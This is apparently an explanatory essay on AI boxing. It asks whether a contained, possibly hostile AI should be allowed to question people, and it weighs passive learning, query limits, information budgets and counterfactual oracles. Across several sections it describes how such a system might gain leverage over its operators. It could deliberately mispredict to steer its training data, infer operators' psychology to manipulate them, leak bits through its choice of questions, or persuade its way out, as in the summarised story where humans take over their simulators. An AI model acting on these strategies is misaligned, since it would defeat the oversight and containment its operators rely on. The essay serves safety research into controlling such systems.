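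The laboratory could accidentally let the system's errors influence what it reads next. Engineers usually watch the loss, and they may add more text on subjects the system predicts badly. A hostile system that wanted to learn about safety inspectors might therefore deliberately predict text about them badly. Training discourages this because every adjustment favours better predictions, but the laboratory could rule it out by fixing the data and their order before training begins.

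### What text reveals about the people who wrote it

Human text is a record of human behaviour. A manual for fitters shows how its writers expect fitters to work, and letters or court transcripts show much more. In a conversation transcript, the next words are often a reply to a message the system has just read, so a system that predicts them well has learned something about how people respond to messages. It would need that knowledge to manipulate people.

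Text also contains the results of other people's experiments. A salesman's memoir may explain which offers worked, and a psychology paper may report what happened when researchers imposed a deadline on half of their volunteers. The passive learner can use these results without running the tests itself, which reduces the advantage of testing people over watching them. That advantage is greatest when nobody has tried the test before or written down the result.

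Ordinary writing can reveal facts about an individual too. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, the writer never names their city but complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne.

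So deleting names and addresses from the laboratory's records would not make the staff anonymous to the system. But those tests concerned attributes that people often reveal without noticing. They don't show that a model could work out how the metallurgist would react to an unusual request, because his writing may contain no evidence of this.

### The Solomonoff bound

Around 1960, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that shows how far passive learning can go in principle. It considers every computer program that might be producing the data. It initially gives a program of *k* bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so shorter programs count for more. As each new bit arrives, it drops the programs that predicted a different bit. No real computer could run this predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and solve the halting problem.

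Suppose a program of *k* bits really does produce the data. Because the predictor never drops that program, it must give the true sequence a total probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. That total is the product of the probabilities *p*ₜ that it gave to each bit that actually came next, so taking logarithms gives

Σ −ln *p*ₜ ≤ *k* ln 2.

The squared error (1 − *p*ₜ)² is never greater than −½ ln *p*ₜ, so the squared errors add up to at most (ln 2)/2 times *k*, even if the sequence never ends. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives the bound this way.

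People are not so predictable, but a result that Solomonoff published in 1978 covers sources that involve chance. Let *μ* be the true source, *M* the ideal predictor and *K*(*μ*) the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities. Then

Σ E[(*M*(0 | past) − *μ*(0 | past))²] ≤ ((ln 2)/2) *K*(*μ*) + a constant,

where E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives ln 2 instead of half that, because its sum counts the error on 0 and the error on 1 separately.

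The predictor's expected total squared error over all time has a fixed limit, which is higher for a more complicated source. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a billion bits were enough to describe how people write. Ignoring the constant, the limit would be about 347 million. Each probability that is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average there could be at most about 35 billion such errors. In a collection of ten trillion characters, at eight bits each, that is at most about one bit in 2,300.

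### What the bound leaves open

The allowance covers the whole text, but a hostile system may care about only a few of its bits. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a source that generates realistic films is extremely complicated, so the bound allows a huge number of errors. Similarly, a manager's rule for approving recipes might be simple even if the process that produces the recipes is complicated.

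Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a better bound for this case. If a program of *k* bits computes the rule within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the rule's verdicts total at most about *k*³, apart from a constant and some logarithms, whatever inputs arrive. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit for some sequences, though very slowly. Both results assume that the learner sees the correct verdict after every prediction. Neither result limits when the errors occur, so one could occur on the only recipe that matters.

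Solomonoff's average also gives weight only to what the source produces. If the records come from years in which no machine pleaded with the director to open the box, a system can predict them perfectly and still fail to predict what he would do if one did. Two models of him could fit every record even if one predicts that he would open the box and the other that he would cut the power, and their disagreement would add nothing to the error.

 

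*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that two models can fit the same past but differ about everything the agent hasn't tried. For any environment, it constructs a second environment that behaves identically while the agent follows a certain policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from that policy. An agent that always follows the policy can't discover which environment it is in.

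These twins are deliberately strange, and a sensible learner would dismiss most of them. If the records show the director refusing or granting other people's pleas, the system can make a reasonable guess about how the director would respond to its own. The bound allows for good guesses about new situations but doesn't guarantee them.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a sufficiently fast and intelligent mind needs very little data. In the story, the average human is as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 140 today. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about seven weeks they deliver 4,194,304 bits, about as much information as an 87,000-word novel.

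Scientists notice that the message nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, and work out that it is a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. They spend ten years on it. In one theory, the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To check their theories, they show the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the rest, and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional theory. By the fifth grid, the picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

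The senders turn out to be rather slow aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humans watch them sign with their tentacles, guess at their psychology and plan how to persuade them. The humans then persuade the aliens to give them access to the alien internet, and take over. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so one alien minute is more than 100,000 human years.

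Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks people wrongly assume that the limits must be close to what they are used to.

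A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes the claim about the apple. A few frames might show that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate, but after that each new frame adds less information, and the 21st may add almost nothing. The frames also wouldn't show the apples attracting each other. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. A viewer who saw both apples fall side by side would have some reason to doubt that masses attract each other at all.

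Many other theories fit the video equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Physicists distinguished between such theories with specially built equipment, such as the apparatus Henry Cavendish used to measure the attraction between metal balls. titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics whose code contains no theory of gravity.

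This objection to deducing relativity from an apple is strong if Yudkowsky meant that the system would consider relativity likely, not merely possible. It is weaker against a system that reads human text, because nearly everything people write contains evidence about them, whereas a video shows almost no trace of the attraction between two apples. Developers also train language models on trillions of words, compared with one novel's worth of data in the first grid.

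The story's other assumptions favour the humans. They have half a billion years, and they begin with mathematics, computers and a theory of evolution, which they developed by living in a rich world. A real boxed system would have limited computing power, although it could acquire much of our knowledge by reading.

The story also gives some support to a ban on queries. The humans work out the aliens' physics by watching, but they can only guess at the aliens' psychology that way. They persuade the aliens after the aliens have shown them how to signal back.

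### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

The best direct test of learning about people from examples is a model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person chose and what happened next. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model, to predict the choices. The training added parameters equal to only 0.15 per cent of the original model and took about five days on a single processor.

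Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. The table converts the average losses into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to people's actual choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before the training | Specialist psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
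| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Llama's results, in the middle column, may matter more for a box. Its developers had not set out to make it a model of human choice, and it had not trained on this collection of choices, yet it predicted new people's choices almost as well as models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

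Centaur could still have learned tricks specific to these experiments. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A", which a model that understood it would follow. According to Live Science, they suspect that Centaur had memorised patterns. Ding compares it to an overprepared student who can guess the answers without understanding the material, and points out that a test made up of the same kind of questions may not reveal this.

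Other critics question whether Centaur works like a mind. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found considerable differences between Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and those of people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that the model reproduces human output without the constraints that psychological theories place on human learning. This criticism is serious if the aim is to explain the mind, but a hostile system would only need the predictions to be right.

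A more relevant criticism concerns predictions over many steps. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting someone's next choice, given all the earlier ones, from generating a whole series of choices without that record. In one of their tests, the player repeatedly chooses between two options. The first pays off 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that always repeats the player's last choice predicts most rounds correctly, because people seldom switch. But when it has to generate every choice itself, it keeps choosing the same option even after the odds swap.

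Centaur had a milder form of this weakness. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, based on total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often the model chose the better option in each round. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people.

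Suppose a system predicts each of a person's reactions correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent. A plan that depends on ten reactions in a row will go as predicted only about 35 per cent of the time. A system that receives each reply can correct its course after a mistake, so it doesn't need to predict the whole series in advance. Passive learning may therefore be good enough for a system in conversation long before it is good enough for one that gets no replies.

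Researchers who use Centaur in place of volunteers seem to have met a similar limit. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) finds that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can hold for real people, but the tasks were close to those in its training data and their rounds were independent of each other. According to the paper, the case for using human participants gets stronger as tasks get further from the training data. A boxed system facing a task far from its examples would likewise have reason to make a query.

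### Choosing examples that leave people out

If text reveals too much about people, operators could try to supply examples that don't. Yudkowsky's point about correlation implies that, ideally, nothing in the data should be even slightly more likely under one theory of human beings than under another. No useful data are likely to meet that standard, but some come much closer than others.

| Examples loaded into the box | What they reveal about people | Use for designing an alloy |
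|---|---|---|
| General human text | Much of what people have written about themselves | High |
| A handbook of metals | Their language, units and engineering needs | High |
| Raw measurements of metal samples | Which samples they chose to measure | Moderate |
| Theorems with formal proofs | Which theorems they cared about | Low |

The handbook would reveal more than its editors intended. Decimal numbers might suggest that we have ten fingers, and a temperature scale with 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water suggests that water matters to us. A superintelligence could probably guess from the tables that people fly, but it would struggle to work out how a particular metallurgist reacts to flattery.

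Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, turns this idea into a plan for building a superintelligence that knows very little. He separates the ability to learn from what a system has learned. A baby, for example, can learn any human language without being born knowing its words. Drexler suggests asking an advanced AI to produce the smallest possible system that still learns extremely well. MDL stands for "minimum description length", a measure of size. A dictionary is large and easy to supply later, so a compact learner would leave it out. The learner also couldn't reconstruct the dictionary by reasoning alone, because mathematics doesn't determine whether the people outside speak English or Chinese.

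The operators would then control everything the learner is told, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They would train separate copies as narrow specialists, each on a small set of material that people had checked. They could restart a specialist from the same saved state for every task so that it doesn't accumulate information. Different specialists would handle different parts of a problem and exchange formal descriptions instead of ordinary language.

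For the alloy laboratory, one specialist would talk to the metallurgist, another would turn his wishes into a list of temperatures, loads and chemical limits, and a third would design the alloy, seeing only that list. The third would know a lot about metal and perhaps almost nothing about people, but the first would have to know the metallurgist's language and some of his preferences.

Drexler concedes that the knowledge a system could infer from informal material "may be extraordinarily hard to judge", and that some tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He also warns that specialized systems that are safe individually could form a dangerous system together. His plan assumes that developers gain the necessary ability to improve AI before any of their systems becomes a dangerous agent, or that they can return to an earlier version and gain that ability another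 way. Otherwise they would be relying on an untrusted system to build the harmless one.

His design also allows queries. If the list of requirements is ambiguous or contradictory, a specialist reports this, and the metallurgist has to clear it up. The restriction to formal descriptions leaves much less room for persuasive wording, since a request like "maximum load: missing" gives no reason to hurry. But the system would still have some influence over what it learns next.

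### Filtering and its limits

Recent experiments show that leaving material out of a language model's training can limit what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and performed about as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

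Producing the same ignorance of people would be much harder. Dangerous biology is a narrow subject with distinctive vocabulary, so a filter can remove it and leave most text alone. A filter for human behaviour would have to remove nearly everything except technical data. If ten billion sentences revealed something about people and the filter caught 99.9 per cent of them, ten million would remain. A superintelligence might also reconstruct missing facts from the remaining text, which small language models are poorly equipped to do.

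O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use the missing information when they supplied it in the text the model was working on. A boxed AI that was still ignorant after months of training could therefore learn what had been withheld from a single informative reply by an operator.

A laboratory that couldn't find enough clean data might ask another AI to write some. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a hidden risk in this. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed any that broke the required format, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the training, even though the training data contained only numbers.

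The experiment shows that someone who finds nothing about a subject in the data can't be sure the data carry nothing related to it. It does not show that a system could learn human psychology from lists of numbers, because the models passed on a disposition rather than a set of facts. The effect also generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so a laboratory that uses AI-written examples would be wise to take them from a model unrelated to the one in the box.

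### Could a system that only reads become capable at all?

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, raised nearly the opposite objection in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. He argues that intelligence depends on a rich and continuous exchange between senses, actions and the outside world, so a closed system would not become superintelligent. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the "global brain".

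If he is right, a system that learns only from examples would be safe because it would not be very capable, and the laboratory would have no reason to build it. Language models are evidence against the strong form of this view. Llama acquired most of its knowledge from text, without a body, and could then predict human choices in experiments about as well as specialist models. But it is far from a superintelligence, and developers now use extensive trial and error to improve their best systems, so learning from text alone may not be enough to reach the highest levels of ability.

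Even then, the interaction would not have to involve people. A boxed system could practise in a simulated world, test its programs by running them, or check its proofs with a program inside the box. To study alloys, it could use a simulation of metal. Heylighen's argument counts against a complete ban on interaction, but it gives much less reason to let the system question the metallurgist.

### From training to use

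A system that learns only from given examples can still ask questions when people use it. To generate text with a next-word predictor, a program picks a word according to the system's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Human text contains many questions, so the system will produce questions too. If the metallurgist describes the bolt he needs, a likely continuation is "How hard do fitters tighten it?", because an engineer might well ask that. The system can write the question without any wish to learn about fitters.

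Once he answers, his reply becomes part of the text the system uses to predict its next words. Its parameters have not changed, but it can use the reply for the rest of the conversation. If the laboratory later adds the conversation to its training data, the next version will learn from replies to questions that the earlier version chose.

Restarting the system from a saved state, as Drexler proposes, would stop it from carrying replies over to the next task. But it could still ask one question after another within a task, and the metallurgist would remember all of them after the restart.

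## What would the ban cost, and would a limit on queries do instead?

A boxed system that is not allowed to ask questions must rely on what its operators thought to tell it. If nobody at the alloy laboratory mentions that fitters tighten the bolts by hand, the system may design a bolt that only a power tool can tighten. How much this matters depends on what people use the system for. Some uses need no questions, but they tend not to be the most valuable ones.

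### A box that only reports proofs

The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is among the most restricted boxes anyone has proposed. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The operators write a theorem in formal notation and give it to the AI, which searches for a proof. A separate program, the checker, tests whether each line of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier lines. It outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if the proof is invalid or the AI offers none. The operators then destroy the proof without reading it.

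If the checker works, a hostile AI can't make it report a proof that doesn't exist. The AI can only choose between confirming a truth and staying silent. It also has no use for queries, because whether the theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on facts about the outside world.

Arbital points out that nobody knows how to use such a box to change large events. If it reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, the world would be about as safe from hostile AI as before. AI safety researchers rarely have a precise theorem whose proof would solve their problem, and finding the right theorem is most of the work. The AI might be able to suggest theorems, but it would be composing those messages itself. A hostile AI could propose a design for a "safe" successor, with a valid proof of a property that turns out not to be enough to make it safe.

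The essay *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* gives a more optimistic account of what people could do with yes-or-no answers. Suppose the laboratory could write a complete mathematical specification of the alloy it wants, and a 200-bit code could describe any recipe. The laboratory would ask the AI whether any recipe that meets the specification has a code starting with 0. If so, it would ask about 00, and if not, about 10. After about 200 questions, it would have a complete recipe. This procedure always leads to the first suitable code in numerical order, so the AI could not choose which recipe the laboratory gets.

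A suitable recipe can prove a "yes", but a "no" is harder to prove because it covers every possible recipe. The essay proposes using interactive proofs, in which a simple checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man's friend claims that two balls have different colours. The man holds them behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. In the box, a program would act as the checker, and only its verdict would leave the box. Computer scientists have proved that such exchanges can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took.

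The AI would still have some influence. It could withhold certain answers to steer the operators towards other questions, or vary how long it takes to reply. Timing is easy to deal with, because the operators can release every verdict at a fixed deadline and treat a missing answer as a refusal. Withholding is harder to deal with, and the essay calls it a potentially fatal obstacle. The operators could partly remedy it by deciding before they start what they will ask after each possible answer, but they may not know enough to plan well.

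The approach also requires a mathematical specification, which seems realistic for a computer circuit and perhaps for some molecules, but not for everything a bolt must withstand in ten years of use. For most practical problems, the operators must either anticipate which facts the system needs or let it ask for them.

### Safety schemes that rely on asking

The ban may also reduce safety, because several proposals make AI systems safer by having them ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose mistakes can be impossible to undo. In each round, it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks compound. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe each day has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 1,000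 days.

They prove that without further assumptions, any learner that asks more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. They then assume that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of rules simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, and that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these two conditions, there is a learner whose rate of asking and total extra risk, compared with the mentor, both approach zero over time.

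A boxed oracle does not act on its own, so its operators can take the mentor's place and check its answers before using them. But they can't check everything, so someone has to choose what to check.

In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Paul Christiano considers a system that predicts how a human would answer 100,000 questions a day, when the human has time to answer only one. The day goes badly if even one prediction is unacceptable. Christiano assumes that some good predictor exists, and that on whatever examples people supply, the system's total loss will be at most ten bits more than the good predictor's. He also assumes that all of a day's predictions are acceptable if their combined expected loss is less than one bit more than the good predictor's.

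Suppose the human answers one of each day's 100,000 questions, picked at random. On a bad day the system is at least one bit worse over all 100,000, so it loses on average at least 1/100,000 of a bit on the question the human answers. Its losses on the answered questions can total at most ten bits, which allows as many as 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years.

Christiano would like to do much better, but he doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. In the difficult case, 1,024 equally likely predictors agree on everything except that each gives a strange answer to a different question. Each human answer can then expose at most one of them. Ten bits are enough to single out one of the 1,024, which is where the figure of about 1,000 comes from.

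If the system keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and at least one in a thousand of them is good, standard methods come close to this limit. Each day the human answers the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. A powerful predictor may not contain such a list in a readable form. Christiano therefore considers asking the predictor for questions that it predicts it will answer badly, though he does not know how to make this work in the worst case. He wants a method that works even if the predictor's errors are adversarial. But letting a hostile predictor write the questions would give it the freedom that the ban is supposed to take away.

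### Asking only when unsure

A learner can also leave the choice of questions to someone else and decide only when to ask. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework for such learners. For each question, the learner must either give an accurate prediction or say "I don't know" and receive the correct answer. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the framework's aim as learning the rule exactly with as few abstentions as possible.

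Arbital's *Reliable prediction* gives an example with 100 experts, one of whom is good. If all the experts with good records agree, the learner outputs their prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the human's answer and adjusts the experts' scores. If the experts give plain yes-or-no predictions and the good one is never wrong, every disagreement exposes at least one bad expert, so the learner queries the human at most 99 times and never makes a mistake.

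Following the majority, as in Angluin's method, takes far fewer answers but allows mistakes. With a million experts, it makes at most about twenty mistakes, while the cautious learner might need 999,999 answers. The cautious method is therefore attractive when a mistake is far worse than an extra question and there are few candidates. According to Arbital, similar guarantees are hard to prove for much richer sets of hypotheses.

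Jessica Taylor applied this idea to Christiano's problem in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. She worried that a hostile predictor might deliberately disagree with the good one about a bizarre question, so that a system looking for disagreements would put it to the human, and that the question itself might do damage. In her version, questions arrive one at a time from ordinary use, and the system deals with each before it sees the next. It asks the human only if predictors with good records disagree significantly about the current question.

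A hostile predictor could still wait for a question that suits it and then disagree. If 100,000 questions arrive in a day and it can force the human to answer one of them, its choice can carry up to log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. But it can't write the question, and a question that came up naturally is much less likely to harm its reader. If its prediction is wrong, it also loses some of the good record that gave it influence.

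This makes Taylor's scheme easier to reconcile with a strict box than Christiano's, because the system chooses only whether to answer a question that somebody else wrote or leave it to a human. In the alloy laboratory, the operator might ask how the metallurgist would rate a recipe. If the system answers "unsure", the metallurgist has to rate it himself. He then decides separately whether to tell the system his rating, though the scheme requires it.

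The predictors may also disagree when there is no time to wait for a human. Taylor suggests searching in advance for questions likely to cause disagreement, but with a weak search that does not examine the predictors' internals. This is meant to keep a hostile predictor from steering the search towards a question it has carefully designed.

A related method has worked in a small simulation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that imitates a human demonstrator. It takes the most probable models of her behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest values are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which add up to 0.8, so the program asks the demonstrator to act in the remaining 20 per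 cent of cases.

In the simulation, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't suit them. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps required no recommendation, so it did a smaller share of the work on its own than one might infer from these numbers.

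How well this would work with hostile models is less clear. If a billion of them seemed more probable than the correct model, and each would attack on a different question, the demonstrator might have to answer a billion questions to expose them all. Fewer answers might be enough, since many of the models would probably attack at the same important moments. But nobody knows how many such models a realistic system would have to consider.

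### Refusing to answer instead of asking

An uncertain system could also give no answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that combines several models, some of which may be hostile. The method picks a model at random, generates an answer with it and checks how probable that answer is under each model. It is more likely to release the answer if the answer is probable under several of them.

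Suppose three systems design an alloy and the laboratory assumes that at least two are safe. One system produces a recipe that it assigned a probability of 0.1 and the other two each assigned 0.001. To get the probability of accepting the recipe, the method divides the average of the two smallest probabilities, 0.001, by the average of all three, 0.034, which gives about 3 per cent. If it rejects the recipe, it tries again, stopping after *R* attempts in total.

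Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, where *s* is the number of models the user assumes to be safe. Each answer can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of hidden information. If *R* is 31, that is five bits per answer, so a hundred answers could leak up to 500 bits.

The method needs no human reply and no definition of harm, but the models must give similar probabilities to the same answers. With *R* = 31, it would give up only about 4 per cent of the time if each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, but 97 per cent of the time if the chance were 0.1 per cent. Safe models often word long texts so differently that their likely answers overlap very little, so the method would probably suit a short recipe in a fixed format much better than a long report. A laboratory that adopted it would get fewer answers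 but wouldn't have to let the systems question anyone.

### Four softer rules

Under Taylor's scheme, the system can't choose its words but still has some choice about when to ask. Operators could restrict queries in other ways. The search for a manager's risk threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 is a simple test of how much each rule would help.

| Rule | Who words the query | What the system can learn about the threshold |
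|---|---|---|
| No restriction | The system | Finds it to within 0.001 in 10 questions |
| Choice from a human-written list | Humans | The same, if the list covers the scale |
| All queries fixed before any reply | The system | Needs about 1,000 questions |
| Instruments only | The system, within a set format | Nothing from the replies, if no person affects them |
| Total budget of five bits | The system | Narrows it to 1/32 of the scale |

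A list written by humans prevents persuasive wording and false premises, such as the wrong melting point that tests whether the metallurgist notices errors. But the system can still learn efficiently. If the list contains 1,024 questions of the form "Would you approve a risk of 0.300?", the system can halve the range with each choice. Its choices also send information out. Each one can carry ten bits, so a hundred choices a day can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text.

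Such a list is useful only if its questions take a lot of work to answer. Otherwise, the operators could load all the answers into the box and avoid queries altogether. But if the staff have time to answer only ten questions a week, it helps a lot to know which ten the system needs.

Making the system submit all its queries before it sees any reply removes most of its advantage in the search for a threshold. Without replies, it can't keep halving the remaining range, so it has to spread its questions over the whole scale, much like a passive learner. The rule hardly matters for other secrets. To identify which of fifty employees is at the terminal, the system could give each a binary number and ask whether each digit is a one. Six questions are enough, and none depends on an earlier reply. The rule therefore works best when people can answer only simple questions about cases. The rule also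 lets the system choose the wording of its queries, and it can now send all its persuasion in one message.

The two rules work better together. If the system must pick ten questions at once from the list of 1,024, its selection carries about 78 bits out, and the replies can narrow the threshold only to about one eleventh of the scale. That would substantially restrict a weak system. A superintelligence would still choose its ten questions well, but it couldn't follow up on a surprising reply until the next batch.

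For the laboratory, letting the system query only instruments is probably the best compromise, because an alloy designer needs measurements most. The operators would have to limit the testing machine's settings so that the system couldn't break it and bring in a technician. But measurements can't show what fitters do with a bolt or whether the customer would accept a heavier one. The restriction also wouldn't work for Christiano's or Taylor's schemes, which depend on human judgment.

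### Can operators set a budget in bits?

A limit on the total number of bits has some support from control theory. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. For example, if a lock has a 20-bit code and allows a single attempt, a blind guess succeeds about once in a million times. Each bit of information about the code can at best double that chance, so ten bits raise it to about one in a thousand. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because reasoning can't supply the missing facts about the lock.

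This suggests a different definition of a safe box. Let *I*<sub>*X*</sub> be the amount of information about its surroundings that a system would need for a dangerous act *X*, such as escaping, and let *I*<sub>*T*</sub> be the amount it has at time *T*. The box holds as long as *I*<sub>*T*</sub> is less than *I*<sub>*X*</sub>, however intelligent the system is. The operators would count the information the system started with and any it received later, and stop before the total reached *I*<sub>*X*</sub>.

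Nobody knows how to calculate *I*<sub>*X*</sub> when *X* involves people. A lock's design determines how many bits are needed to open it, but the number needed to persuade a particular guard depends on his character and on what else the system knows. That number may be very small. Under the idealised assumptions of the earlier examples, a hostile system could find the manager's threshold in ten yes-or-no replies, identify the employee at the terminal in six and learn which errors the metallurgist misses in seven. Those replies total 23 bits, less than three characters of plain text.

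A budget for queries alone would also leave out most of what the system receives. A budget of 1,000 bits for replies would add only 0.0025 per cent to the forty million bits in the handbook, though those bits could matter more than all the rest because the system chose them. A few bits may also give access to many more, as when a short password opens a long file. The operators would therefore have to count the file too, and make sure that the system could not reach further information without their noticing.

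One could also delay all information by a day before the system receives it. This would hinder a system that needed current prices to manipulate a market, but it would do little against one that studied lasting habits, such as how carefully the metallurgist checks a recipe.

A budget may still be useful as a second line of defence. It limits the damage from an unnoticed mistake in another rule, and a program can enforce it by counting. But a budget small enough to keep a superintelligence from learning anything dangerous about its operators would leave almost no room for useful replies.

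### Two oracles that never ask

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two systems that answer questions but don't need to ask any. They assume that at least one of the messages an oracle could write would get it released. They try to design its rewards and the answers it can choose from so that it won't, or can't, send that message.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random process decides whether to "erase" the answer, which means hiding it from people for good. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, the system shuts down and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what really happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let *F* be the true value, *o* the answer and *I*<sub>*E*</sub> a number that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.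 A suitable reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> × (100 − (*F* − *o*)²),

where the 100 only makes the example easier to follow.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read a prediction. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions could say 10.5 and be exactly right, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

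Now suppose the counterfactual oracle has a 1 per cent chance of erasure. An answer of 6 earns 0 in 99 per cent of cases and 100 in the other 1 per cent, for an expected reward of 1. An answer of 10.5 would be wrong by 4.5 in that 1 per cent, so its expected reward is about 0.8. A message that persuaded the reader to open the box would earn nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when anyone reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world doesn't affect its reward.

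The operators get less accurate forecasts as a result. They read the prediction of 6, and the company then makes 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. This hardly matters for questions such as the strength of a metal sample, which doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. It matters more in a case from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), in which a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt and the prediction scares off the investors.

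Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erasures. With one question a week and a 1 per cent chance of erasure, erasures average almost two years apart. After each one, the laboratory must still cast and test the alloy without anyone seeing the recipe, or the oracle will have no reason to get such questions right. The laboratory also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then base its forecast on people reading the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

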